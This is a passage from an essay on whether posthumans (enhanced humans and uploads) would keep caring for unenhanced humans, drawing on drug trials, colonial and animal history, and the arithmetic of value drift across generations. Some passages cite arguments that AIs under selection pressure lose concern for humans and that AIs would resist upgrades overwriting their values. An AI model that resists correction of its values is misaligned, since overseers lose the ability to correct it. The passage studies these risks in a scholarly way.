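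They start from the fact that it is usually much easier to do harm than good. A driver can kill a dozen people in a crowd within seconds, but will probably never get the chance to save a dozen lives. Science increases the harm that one person can do, and cognitive enhancement would increase the number of people able to do it. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could, and one in a thousand has the ability. If the two are unrelated, eight people among eight billion have both the will and the ability. If enhancement gave the ability to one person in ten, there would be 800, and moral enhancement would have to make such malice a hundred times rarer to bring the number back to eight.

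The danger Persson and Savulescu describe would make it harder for posthumans to pass the test of coverage. They think that altruism and a sense of fairness have a partly biological basis, so science might find ways to strengthen them, though they admit that such methods are a long way off. If safe methods ever exist, they think there are strong reasons to make them compulsory, because the people who need them most will be the least inclined to use them. But unenhanced humans would probably be unable to force posthumans to use them.

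The philosopher John Harris (2011) argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that people unable to do wrong would deserve no credit for doing right. He cites Milton's God, who made humans able to stand but "free to fall", and thinks a treatment that took away this freedom would not be worth it. Persson and Savulescu answer that a naturally kind person, who would never dream of hitting a child, is no less free than a bully. A treatment that gave more people such a character needn't take away anyone's ability to choose.

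Humans living alongside posthumans might see the loss of this freedom as an advantage, because they would care more about whether their neighbours could attack them than about whether those neighbours deserved praise for refraining. But they should worry about Harris's other argument, that acting well depends heavily on understanding the consequences and that stronger feelings can get in the way. A nurse who can't bear to hurt a crying child will be bad at giving vaccinations. Harris therefore puts more trust in reasoning and education than in treatments that act on the emotions. This is reasonable for people who already want to do good, but it does not change the clever amoralist.

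Pearce is also sceptical of medicating everyone. He doubts that people would agree to take drugs from childhood, and worries that people made more trusting by the drugs would be easy to exploit. He would rather change the genes behind unfriendliness, though he expects many religious and traditional people to refuse, and foresees centuries of messy political compromise.

### What the drug trials found

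Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and in bonding between mothers and babies, once looked like the best candidate. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo, then had them play a game with real money. An investor could send money to a stranger, who received three times as much and chose how much to return. Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 13 sent everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo.

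The strangers who received the money were no more generous after taking oxytocin. So even if the result was real, the drug had made people more trusting but not more trustworthy. Humans who had to rely on posthumans would want the posthumans to be trustworthy, and a drug that made the humans more trusting might put them at greater risk.

The result has also not held up well. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Gideon Nave and colleagues, 2015) reviewed later attempts to repeat it and found that their combined effect was not reliably different from zero. *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, 2020) tested 677 men, following a plan published in advance, and found no overall effect on trust. Ernst Fehr, one of the economists who ran the 2005 experiment, also worked on this study. In *Is there a publication bias in behavioural intranasal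 oxytocin research on humans?*, Anthony Lane and colleagues (2016) reviewed their own laboratory's oxytocin studies. Together, the studies showed no reliable effect, but journals had mostly published the ones that seemed to show one, which could make the literature too optimistic.

Other experiments suggested that any warmth oxytocin produced might extend only to a person's own group. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011), in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism*, gave Dutch men oxytocin or a placebo and asked them about dilemmas in which one person would have to die to save several others. That person sometimes had a Dutch name and sometimes a German or Arab one. Men who had taken oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice a person with a Dutch name than one with a foreign name, mostly because they had become more protective of the Dutch.

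These experiments were small and should be treated with the same caution as the trust result. But if a treatment made posthumans more devoted to one another and no kinder to anyone else, it could leave unenhanced humans worse off than if nobody had taken it. Pearce acknowledges this risk and concludes that people would also need a much wider idea of who counts as "us".

Drugs that act on serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, have given slightly more encouraging results. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant. It made them less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, and less likely to reject an unfair share of some money when rejecting it would leave both players with nothing. People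 disagree about whether these changes are improvements. Refusing to push a man in front of a runaway tram avoids harming him but may let five other people die, and always accepting unfair offers may encourage the people who make them.

A later experiment by Crockett and colleagues (2015), *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making*, measured concern for someone who couldn't retaliate. In it, 175 healthy adults chose between different sums of money and different numbers of mildly painful electric shocks, which would go either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. People who had taken a placebo gave up about 44 pence on average to spare the stranger one shock, and about 35 pence to spare themselves one. After a dose of citalopram, the figures were about 73 pence and 60 pence.

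Of the results in these trials, this one comes closest to what unenhanced humans would want. But participants took only one dose, were tested within hours, and had to give up only a few pence to do the right thing. The trial did not show whether they would have given up a house, or whether they would have felt the same about a member of a group they despised. They also became keener to avoid pain themselves, so the drug may have made them more averse to pain in general rather than more caring.

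Some of the volunteers instead took levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels and that doctors prescribe for the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. They gave up about 35 pence to spare either themselves or the stranger a shock, so the extra concern for the stranger had disappeared. A posthuman that adjusted its own brain chemistry to think faster or move better might likewise weaken its concern for humans without meaning to, and perhaps without noticing.

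## What past dealings between unequal groups show

The experiments on kindness lasted a few hours and involved small sums of money, whereas some groups in history have held power over others for generations. Most people who write about posthumans draw on that history. Chu cites the Spanish empire and modern wildlife protection to argue that the strong exploit others out of need or weakness, and that wealth makes them gentler. Warwick cites cows, and Annas cites Cortés. Each picked examples that suited his conclusion, so this section looks at several cases, including some that none of them chose.

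### Neanderthals

Chu writes that as *Homo sapiens* spread around the world, all its close relatives "were wiped out within a short period of time". They certainly disappeared. According to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Neanderthals originated in Eurasia around 400,000 years ago, modern humans had spread through the region by about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals were probably gone by 39,000 years ago.

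There is little evidence that modern humans wiped out Neanderthals by killing them. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated claims of direct confrontations, although modern humans may have kept Neanderthals out of the best places to live. The genetic dilution paper lists four kinds of explanation, which could all be partly true: Neanderthal numbers were too small, the environment changed, modern humans outcompeted them, or the two populations merged. *Reconstructing Prehistoric Viral Genomes from Neanderthal Sequencing Data* adds a further possible explanation, diseases that modern humans carried.

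Climate alone seems unlikely to explain the Neanderthals' extinction. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate was shrinking, but it had been about as small roughly 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and Neanderthals survived both times. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* was new. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* links the extinction to the supply of herbivores, which both populations hunted.

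Neanderthals may also have been vulnerable before modern humans arrived. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that the last European Neanderthals were genetically very similar, because most of them descended from a population that began to spread from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* compares estimates of their total number in Europe, which range from 5,000 to 150,000. If the lowest estimates are right, a few bad winters and a shortage of mates might have wiped them out even if modern humans had done nothing.

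Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get 1 or 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some people in Papua New Guinea and the Philippines get several per cent from the Denisovans, another extinct group. Interbreeding can end a small population without violence. If newcomers made up 1 per cent of the parents in a Neanderthal population in every generation, less than 2 per cent of its ancestry would still be Neanderthal after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years.

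This ending may not have been gentle. DNA doesn't show whether the parents were willing, and nothing else from the period shows what the two kinds of human thought of each other.

Neanderthals and modern humans both made stone tools and hunted the same animals. Their case is therefore more like the start of a posthuman transition, when both sides would still have much the same needs, than its later stages.

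### Tasmania and New Zealand

Colonists left written records, so their motives are easier to discover. Two British colonies make a useful comparison because they were neighbours and were founded within forty years of each other.

Britain settled Tasmania in 1803, when between 3,000 and 15,000 Aboriginal people lived there. The government in London told the colony's founder to win their goodwill and to make the settlers treat them kindly. In the 1820s, sheep farmers spread across the hunting grounds and a war began. It killed more than 200 colonists and perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. Officials put up painted boards promising to hang any murderer, black or white, but they never hanged a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. In the 1830s, the government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most soon died, many from lung diseases, and only 47 were left by 1847.

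Other Aboriginal Tasmanians survived outside the settlement, including women whom seal hunters had taken to islands in Bass Strait. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Aboriginal Tasmanians survived as a people but lost nearly all their land and most of their languages.

In 1840, more than 500 Māori chiefs in New Zealand signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The English text guaranteed Māori possession of their lands for as long as they wished. At the time, New Zealand had 70,000 to 90,000 Māori and about 2,000 Europeans. Māori had muskets and could build forts that withstood artillery, and the settlers bought much of their food from them. A British governor who broke the treaty in its first year would have risked losing the colony.

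The number of Europeans in New Zealand doubled about every four years, and by 1858 they slightly outnumbered Māori. War over land broke out in Taranaki two years later. The government then invaded the Waikato and confiscated more than a million hectares. Disease and poverty harmed Māori further, and the 1896 census counted only about 42,000 of them.

Still, the treaty and the institutions around it gave Māori some means of defending their interests. They had four seats in parliament from 1867. A tribunal set up in 1975 investigates breaches of the treaty, and since 1985 it has been able to hear claims going back to 1840. The Crown has apologised to many tribes and paid compensation worth only a small fraction of what they lost. Nearly 890,000 people, more than one in six New Zealanders, identified as Māori in the 2023 census, but Māori land still makes up only about a twentieth of the country.

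Bargaining power probably explains much of the difference between the colonies, but other conditions differed too. British opinion had changed by 1840, after the campaign against slavery, and events in Tasmania had embarrassed officials. Tasmania's former governor, George Arthur, thought it had been a fatal mistake not to make a treaty there at the outset.

New Zealand is perhaps the closest of these cases to the one Hanson hopes for, in which humans and their successors share a legal system from the beginning. Like Māori, unenhanced humans would start out as the majority, with most of the weapons and land. Encouragingly, Māori used an old promise to recover some of their rights more than a century later. But the promise failed to protect them in the decades when the stronger side was growing fastest, and posthumans who could copy themselves might outnumber humans much sooner than the settlers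 outnumbered Māori.

### Whales, hens and horses

Chu says that people have come to see wildlife as fragile and precious since the Industrial Revolution. Whales are a good test of this because industry provided an early substitute for whale oil in kerosene, which began to replace it in lamps around 1860. Even with this substitute, whalers used powered ships and explosive harpoons to hunt species that had previously been too fast to catch, and manufacturers learned to make whale oil into margarine. Whalers killed nearly three million large whales in the twentieth century.

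The International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial hunting in 1982. By then the largest species were scarce, and most member countries had little or no whaling industry left to lose. Norway and Japan, where companies still wanted to hunt, hunt whales commercially today. Humpback whales have recovered well, but the Antarctic still has far fewer blue whales than it did before the hunting.

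Humans have treated other wild animals in a similarly mixed way. Governments have passed laws to protect many of them and set aside about a sixth of the world's land for conservation. Yet the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists more than 48,000 species as threatened, out of about 170,000 it has assessed. Few people wish these species harm, and most of the damage comes from farming, logging, building and fishing. Indifferent posthumans would also be most likely to harm humans while pursuing other goals.

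The treatment of farm animals is clearer evidence against the idea that wealth makes the strong gentler. World meat production is about five times what it was in 1961, while the human population is about two and a half times as large. People in rich countries generally eat more meat than people in poor ones. Humans now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Most people who buy this meat don't need it to survive and could afford other food.

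Animal welfare laws have come long before people stopped needing animals. In 1822, the British parliament made it an offence to treat horses, cattle and sheep cruelly, when the country still depended on horses to plough fields and move goods. In 1999, the European Union voted to phase out barren battery cages for hens, though Europeans did not intend to give up eggs. But these laws prohibit only harm beyond what using the animals requires, so a hen in a larger cage still goes to slaughter when she lays fewer eggs.

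Humans' treatment of animals is a better guide than their treatment of Neanderthals to how advanced posthumans might treat humans, because the gap between the two sides is large and the weaker side cannot fight back. To be protected as some wildlife is, humans would need to be rare, appealing or easy to leave alone. With a population of eight billion, they are not rare.

### People with severe cognitive disabilities

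Some people have always depended on others who can plan, reason and speak far better than they can. They can't threaten to retaliate, and many can't argue their own case. Their treatment is therefore a fairly close test of what unenhanced humans might expect. It has included one of the worst crimes in modern history and one of the widest promises of equal rights.

Germany's Nazi government passed a sterilisation law in 1933, and doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under it. In 1939, Hitler authorised doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. By August 1941, they had gassed about 70,000 people with mental illnesses and disabilities, according to the organisers' records. Families had begun to work out what was happening, and Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from his pulpit. Hitler halted the gassing, but staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until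 the end of the war. Historians put the total killed in Germany and the occupied countries at around 250,000 or more.

The killers did not want anything their victims had. Propaganda called disabled people "useless eaters", and the programme's statisticians calculated that the first 70,000 deaths would save the state about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years. This case makes Chu's hope that posthumans will have no use for humans less reassuring, because having no use for people can become a reason to get rid of them if keeping them alive takes any resources.

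Germany was also one of the richer and more scientifically advanced countries of its time, but this didn't protect the patients. Some of the most highly trained people in the country ran the killing.

After the war, treatment improved slowly. Many countries kept disabled people in large, bleak institutions for decades, and several continued to sterilise them. Parents' groups and disabled campaigners brought about much of the change. The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006, and more than 190 parties have since joined it. It recognises that disabled people have the same right to life and the same legal standing as everyone else. Practice still falls short of this. People with learning disabilities in England die about twenty years younger than the rest of the population.

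The recovery is evidence that the strong can protect people who have nothing to offer them in trade. But it was helped by two things that posthumans might lack. People with severe disabilities have parents and siblings among the powerful, who love them and can vote. And anyone can have a disabled child or become disabled after a stroke, so people without disabilities have a personal interest in good care. A posthuman who could keep a backup of its mind would have little fear of becoming an unenhanced human, and after enough generations it might have no unenhanced relatives.

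### Does exploitation come from weakness?

Chu blames the brutality of the Spanish conquest on Spain's weak domestic economy, and adds that developed countries no longer need land grabs or forced labour. Spain may fit his account, but the Dutch and British empires don't. The Dutch Republic was probably the richest country in the world per person when its East India Company conquered the Banda Islands in 1621. To gain a monopoly on nutmeg, the company killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. Britain was one of the richest countries in the eighteenth century, when its ships carried more enslaved Africans than those of any other nation. It was the leading industrial power when its colonists took Tasmania.

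Prosperity hasn't ended forced labour. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, more than half of them in upper-middle-income or high-income countries.

Chu could reply that these empires, though not poor, needed nutmeg, sugar or pasture. If "need" covers anything that someone wants and can't get more cheaply elsewhere, he is right that exploitation comes from need. But that claim wouldn't reassure humans, because posthumans might want all sorts of things even if they were rich. His case is stronger if he claims only that particular kinds of exploitation end when a cheaper alternative appears. After tractors replaced plough horses, people no longer beat horses to make them plough faster, but they also kept far fewer horses.

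The strong have sometimes protected the weak only after they stopped wanting what the weak had, as mostly happened with whales. The British signed a treaty with Māori while they still badly wanted Māori land, but they couldn't easily have taken it by force at the time. Laws against cruelty also came early, but they required people to give up little.

The abolition of British slavery is the best case for expecting a more powerful group to be benevolent. Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833, while plantation owners were still using enslaved people to grow sugar. Historians disagree about how profitable the plantations were by then, but the owners clearly didn't want to give up slavery. The government paid them £20 million, about 40 per cent of its yearly spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions for abolition,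 though most of the public gained nothing material from it.

Even here, kindness was only one motive. Tens of thousands of enslaved people had rebelled in Jamaica less than two years earlier, and the revolt convinced many in Britain that slavery was dangerous to maintain. Still, a powerful country accepted a large cost partly because many of its citizens thought slavery was wrong. But Britain had traded in slaves for more than two centuries by then, and posthumans might not give humans that long to wait.

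### Does power make people less attentive?

Historical cases can't separate the effect of power from other influences, so psychologists have tried making people feel powerful in the laboratory. If power itself made people ignore others' points of view, even posthumans who started out considerate might become careless about humans.

In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues published several experiments that seemed to show that power makes people less likely to consider how others see things. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* describes one in which participants drew a letter E on their own foreheads. Someone thinking of the person opposite would draw it so that the other person could read it, and people who felt powerful were less likely to do so.

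In another experiment, 42 students wrote about a time when they either had power over someone or were under someone else's power. They then read about a colleague who had eaten a bad meal and emailed the friend who had recommended the restaurant to say the meal was marvellous. The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had written about having power were more likely to assume that the friend would notice the sarcasm. The difference between the groups was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

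Ebersole (2016) led a repeat of the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people, and the difference fell to 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead experiment in person and tried versions of it online. One online sample, from the United States, leaned in the expected direction, and the others didn't. Their combined results are consistent with no effect, but also with a moderate effect in either direction.

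Some researchers still rely on the original finding. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, says that power may make it harder for people to see others' perspectives, and also cites brain-scan studies. *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (2026) uses the same method of asking people to write about having power. The larger replication casts doubt on the original claim, at least for this method.

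The replication doesn't show that real power is harmless, so the experiments leave the question about as open as it was. Writing about the week you were in charge of a school play is very different from running a country for thirty years. A lasting position of power might change people in ways that a half-hour experiment can't reproduce, or it might attract people who were already inconsiderate.

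### How people judge the enhanced

Humans would also influence the relationship, especially early on, when enhanced people were still few. If humans treated the first enhanced people with fear and contempt, those people would have more reason to see humans as a threat, as Cerqui and Warwick predicted.

Meyer and Asbrock (2018), in *Disabled or Cyborg?*, asked 314 people in Europe and the United States how others in their country see various groups. On a five-point scale of warmth, cyborgs scored 1.33 points below able-bodied people, about level with homeless people. Disabled people with bionic prostheses scored about the same as able-bodied people. But the questionnaire defined a cyborg as someone whose technology had restored or enhanced a function, so a person with a bionic arm could belong to both groups. The word "cyborg" itself therefore seems to explain part of the difference in warmth.

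Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) found in *Human or Robot?* that people dehumanised those who used a product to raise their mental abilities above normal, seeing them as less emotional and more like robots. They did not do this to people who used the same product to restore lost abilities. The effect disappeared when the enhanced person wanted to help others, so early posthumans who sincerely wanted to be useful might also be dehumanised less.

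For *A study and analysis of the moral and ethical perception*, Joy, Hong and Starnes (2025) asked 107 people, mostly students and staff at American universities, which of two pedestrians they would hit if they had to swerve a car. In one scenario, both pedestrians were half machine. Forty-seven people chose to hit the one who had the parts as enhancements, nine chose the one who had them as replacements, and fifty said either was equally acceptable. Many respondents explained that they expected metal bodies to survive a crash better, so their choices may have depended more on what they thought a cyborg was made of than on how much they valued its life.

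People may be most suspicious of technology that augments thinking, the kind of enhancement that Warwick thinks matters most. *The effect of moral evaluations* reports that people are less willing to use technology to augment their thinking than their movement, and suggests that this is because they regard the brain as the seat of identity and morality. Discover's *Americans Fear Enhanced Humans Will Worsen Inequality* quotes a participant in Pew Research Center focus groups who worried that enhanced people "could probably get away with anything".

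Almost none of these respondents had met an enhanced person of the kind they were judging. Attitudes might soften once enhanced people were colleagues and relatives, or harden if they were consistently promoted ahead of everyone else. Still, the surveys suggest that mistrust would exist from the start, before anyone had done anything to deserve it.

### Why the record gives no odds

Counting historical cases does not give a reliable probability that posthumans would treat humans well, because the result depends on which cases we choose. If we count the Neanderthals, Tasmania and farm animals as bad outcomes, and New Zealand and today's disability rights as good ones, the strong behaved well in two cases out of five, or 40 per cent. Adding the Nazi killings and twentieth-century whaling lowers the figure to 29 per cent. If we then add pet dogs, protected gorillas and the abolition of slavery,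 it rises to 50 per cent.

There is no correct way to divide history into cases. Humans' treatment of animals could count as one case, one for each species, or one for each of the roughly 80 billion land animals slaughtered every year. The cases also influenced each other. What happened to Aboriginal Tasmanians affected British policy in New Zealand, and horror at the Nazi killings helped to discredit eugenics. People who argue from history usually choose their examples after deciding which conclusion they want.

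A more basic difficulty is that none of the stronger groups was posthuman. Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, raise this problem for an argument by Nicholas Agar about moral status. Agar observes that rocks have no moral importance, animals who can feel have some, and persons have more, and he infers that sufficiently enhanced beings would probably have more still. Mihailov and Dragomir reply that this short list is very weak evidence about a being with a higher moral status than any person, because such a being would be a new kind of thing. Past sunrises, by contrast, are a reason to expect another because it would be the same kind of event.

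They also point to a trend in the other direction, the gradual extension of rights that Hughes cited against Fukuyama. Better reasoning might therefore lead to more equality rather than a new rank above persons. But their own objection applies here too, because every step in that trend depended on people who had human feelings and often knew members of the group gaining rights. The trend would be better evidence about posthumans who kept those feelings than about those who had replaced them.

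History can disprove general rules about how the strong treat the weak. The colonisation of Tasmania shows that richer and more advanced people don't always treat their neighbours well, even when their government tells them to. British abolition disproves the claim that the strong never give up anything valuable for the sake of the weak. But we can't infer from these cases how often such rules would fail among beings who have never existed.

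## Would concern for humans last through many generations?

The first enhanced people would probably keep their human feelings, and most would be horrified at the thought of harming their unenhanced families and friends. But even if everyone in that first generation cared about ordinary humans, their successors a hundred generations later might not. Their values could change gradually as each generation alters itself or makes the next, a process called value drift.

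A hundred human generations take three thousand years if people have children at thirty, but an upload that replaced itself with a revised copy every month would go through a hundred generations in just over eight years.

### How a line of beings could stop caring

A hypothetical posthuman woman expects to live for a thousand years and has many unenhanced friends. All of them die within a century, and so do the friends she makes among their grandchildren. After losing five or six generations of friends, she turns down her capacity for grief because she wants to be less unhappy. Without intending to, she also becomes less attached to humans, and she makes fewer human friends from then on.

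Someone who lived that long might not be able to refuse all such changes. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. It would have to grow, and he wondered what sympathy it could then have for the person it used to be. If a posthuman can lose sympathy for its younger self, it can presumably lose sympathy for neighbours who still resemble that self.

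Concern could also fade because each generation passes it on imperfectly. In *Eigenism* (2026), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposes a theory of what humans and AIs have reason to care about. He applies a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. For example, someone who knows a letter only from a friend's summary can't learn more about the letter than the summary contains. Hendrycks infers that what a mind passes on inevitably degrades as it goes down a long chain.

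The inequality rules out gains but doesn't require losses, since a perfect copy of a perfect copy is still perfect. A later generation that could read the original letter wouldn't need the summary. Digital successors who kept good records of their founders' values might therefore lose very little of those values through copying.

Good records would not stop people from interpreting the same words differently. Suppose the founders leave an instruction to protect human beings. A later generation of merged people may consider itself human, as Kurzweil expects, and conclude that the instruction applies mostly to them. Another generation may decide that a detailed record of a person is as good as the person. Hendrycks imagines communities that restore the dead from archives, but he insists that this should back up living people and never replace them. Successors who thought living people took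 too many resources to support might drop that condition and sincerely believe they were still following the instruction.

### Selection for those who spend less

Concern for humans could fade even if no posthuman ever changed its mind, because the ones who cared might leave fewer successors. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains that natural selection needs only three conditions, which can hold outside biology: individuals differ, each generation resembles the one before, and some variants spread faster than others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which leads the mother to mate again sooner. A male that cared for every cub would have fewer of his own, and a gene for such kindness would not last. Lions don't need to be malicious or know anything about genes for this to happen.

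Hendrycks's argument is about AIs that companies and armies adopt, copy and replace under pressure from their rivals. It applies less directly to enhanced people, who might spend decades raising one or two children and would not face replacement by a rival firm. It fits uploads much better, since Hanson expected this kind of selection among their copies.

The speed of selection would depend on how much the uploads that care about humans spent on them. Suppose 99 per cent of uploads care about humans and spend 1 per cent of their income on them, while the other uploads spend nothing. Every upload invests its remaining income in making copies, which share the original's outlook. After a hundred generations, the uploads that care would still make up about 97 per cent of the population, and they would keep their majority for about 460 generations. If they spent 10 per cent of their income, they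 would lose their majority after 44 generations and make up about 0.25 per cent of the population after a hundred.

Kindness that used few resources could therefore survive for a long time. It might not decline at all if other uploads preferred to trade with those who were kind to humans, and the extra trade brought in more resources than the kindness used. A civilisation could also prevent this kind of selection by limiting how often anyone copied themselves, as Ćirković's city-state might. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could stop the competition that drives selection, but thinks the coordination would have to be on an unprecedented scale.

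Humans would not immediately suffer if those who cared about them became a smaller share of the population. The carers could still grow richer and support humans as generously as before. Humans would be in danger once the rest of the population wanted what humans had and was strong enough to take it.

### The arithmetic of a hundred generations

The chance that a generation keeps the concern for humans it inherited roughly summarises all three processes. The table shows this chance compounded over many generations, assuming for now that lost concern never returns.

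| Chance that each generation keeps its concern | Chance it lasts 100 generations | Chance it lasts 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Even if each generation had only a 1 per cent risk of losing its concern for humans, the chance of that concern lasting a hundred generations would be about 37 per cent. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 90 per cent over a hundred generations, but about 37 per cent over a thousand.

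Beings that changed quickly would need a much lower risk of losing their concern for humans at each step. For a 90 per cent chance of keeping that concern for a thousand years, the risk could be no more than about 1 in 380 per generation in a line with a new generation every 25 years, but only about 1 in 3.5 million per revision in a line that revised itself every day. The lower figure may be less hopeless than it looks, because a daily revision would probably be a far smaller change than the difference between a parent and a child. The danger is that fast-changing beings could change as much in a few decades as human families do in several millennia.

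Lost concern might also come back. A generation that had forgotten about humans could meet some of them, read old books or reason its way back to caring. Suppose each generation that cares has a 1 per cent risk of losing its concern, and each generation that doesn't care has a 5 per cent chance of regaining it. The chance that the hundredth generation cares is then about 83 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if lost concern never returned. It stays near 83 per cent however many generations follow, because losses and recoveries balance out.

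However, this result depends on humans surviving every lapse. If each uncaring generation also has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, destruction is twice as likely as recovery, and two lapses in three end with no humans left. The chance that humans survive to the hundredth generation and that it cares about them falls to about 51 per cent. After a thousand generations, the chance that any humans remain is less than 1 in 600. Later generations might regret the loss if humans were destroyed.

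These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculations also assume that once a generation has inherited the concern, its chance of keeping it doesn't depend on what happened earlier. This could be wrong in either direction. If there were an even chance that the founders would find a way to fix their values permanently, and otherwise a 2 per cent risk of each generation losing them, the average risk at the start would still be 1 per cent, but the chance of the concern lasting a hundred generations would be 57 per cent. On the other hand, a generation that cared a little less might make less effort to teach its children to care, and the losses would then speed up.

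Concern may also weaken without disappearing. If each generation cared 1 per cent less than its parents, the hundredth would care about 37 per cent as much as the first. That might be enough for the hundredth generation to leave the Earth its tiny share of sunlight, but not to give up something it badly wanted.

### Whether successors would protect their concern

There is good reason to hope the risk per generation would be low. A woman who loves her brother would refuse a pill that made her want to rob him, because she can foresee what she would do after taking it. Bostrom argues that intelligent beings would protect almost any final goal in this way, since they are more likely to achieve a goal if their future selves still have it. Hendrycks similarly expects AIs to welcome upgrades that give them new abilities but to resist ones that overwrite their character or memories.

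Successors who wanted to protect their concern for humans from copying errors could keep three separate records of their values and follow whatever at least two of them agreed on. If each record had a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupt in each generation, independently of the others, and they repaired any damage before the next, two or more records would fail in the same generation only about 3 times in 10,000. The chance of preserving their values through a hundred generations would rise from about 37 per cent with one record to about 97 per cent with three.

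Such a system would not protect concern for humans if its owners decided to change it. Each generation has a reason to protect its own values, which may already differ from the founders'. Even careful generations could drift a long way through small changes. If each being in a line refused any upgrade that would change its values by more than 2 per cent, but accepted one that changed them by 1 per cent, as little as 37 per cent of the founders' values might be left after a hundred upgrades.

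People also willingly give up some things they care about. Hendrycks allows that a rational being could accept losing part of itself if the change made its life much better, as people do when they grow up or give up an old dream. A posthuman who cared a little about humans and a lot about mathematics might not mind losing the first interest if it got more time for the second. Its concern for humans would be safer if it were one of the things it cared about most, but most people's concern for strangers is not that strong.

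A method that reliably preserved the founders' values would preserve bad values as well as good ones, including any contempt the founders had for humans.

### Human attachments

People who enhanced themselves would at least start with human attachments. Vinge thought the best we could ask for was for humans to become their own successors, with any injustice tempered by their knowledge of their roots. But people can know their origins without caring about them, as most people know that they descend from apes and this has done little to help apes.

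Humans are also mostly attached to particular people. A man who uploads himself may keep loving his unenhanced wife and brother for as long as they live. His copies, made after their deaths, will remember them, but his copies' copies may never have met an unenhanced human.

The theory in *Eigenism* gives a way to describe how quickly such attachments fall off. According to Hendrycks, a being's extended self-interest is

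S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

where each w is how well some individual is doing and each c is how connected that individual is to the being in question. Connection depends on how much of the being's own pattern the other individual carries, such as shared memories, values and projects. Anything that many others also carry counts for less, so private jokes between two friends matter more than a language they share with a billion people.

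Hendrycks estimates these connections for a typical person, scaled to add up to 1. The person's own share is 0.577, a spouse's is 0.093 and the family dog's is 0.0038. A foreign stranger's is less than a trillionth. By these figures, all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together matter only slightly more to the person than the dog does. The world's 500 million other primates together matter less than a hundredth as much as the dog.

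He calls the estimates illustrative and some of the inputs informed guesses. He also thinks people have much stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them. The figures are hard to accept as an account of what people owe to foreigners, but less absurd as a rough picture of whom people feel attached to. If posthumans' attachments were similar, the hundredth generation might feel about as attached to unenhanced humans as a typical person does to unfamiliar monkeys.

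The theory also limits how much any human could matter to a much larger mind, because it measures connection as a fraction of the being's whole pattern. If a posthuman's pattern contains a thousand times as much information as a human's, that human could count for at most a thousandth, even if the pattern included all of the human's memories and values and the human shared them with no one else.

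One estimate is more hopeful. Hendrycks gives 0.070 to an AI that has been a close companion for years, assuming it has feelings, which is more than three times what he gives a best friend. If he is roughly right, strong attachments don't depend on common ancestry or similar bodies, and each generation could form new ones with the humans alive at the time. He expects beings with close human companions to band together against anyone who attacked humanity, because they would be defending part of themselves. This would protect humans in the hundredth generation only if that generation still lived among humans and enjoyed their company.

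### Kinship and gratitude

Successors might instead care about humans as relatives. Biologists explain much of the kindness between relatives by kin selection, in which a gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, is greater than the loss to the helper. But relatedness halves with every generation of ordinary descent. After ten generations, a descendant's relatedness to any one ancestor is about one in a thousand, so by this rule the benefit would have to be about a thousand times the loss. Artificial successors would not be genetic relatives, and Hendrycks points out that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs.

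The rule explains how feelings of kinship evolved, but those feelings can extend beyond close genetic relatives. People love adopted children, and some are moved to find a distant ancestor's name in a parish register. A civilisation that told its children stories about its human origins could preserve a sense of family with humans long after genetic relatedness had stopped mattering.

Gratitude has a similar attraction, since the successors would owe their existence to humans, but the humans who deserved that gratitude would be dead. Unenhanced people alive at the time of the hundredth generation would be its distant cousins and would have had no part in creating it. The successors would have to transfer their gratitude from their ancestors to people who merely resembled those ancestors. Someone today may feel grateful to the farmers who kept her family alive three thousand years ago without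 feeling that she owes anything to a farmer she passes on the road.

### I. J. Good's rule

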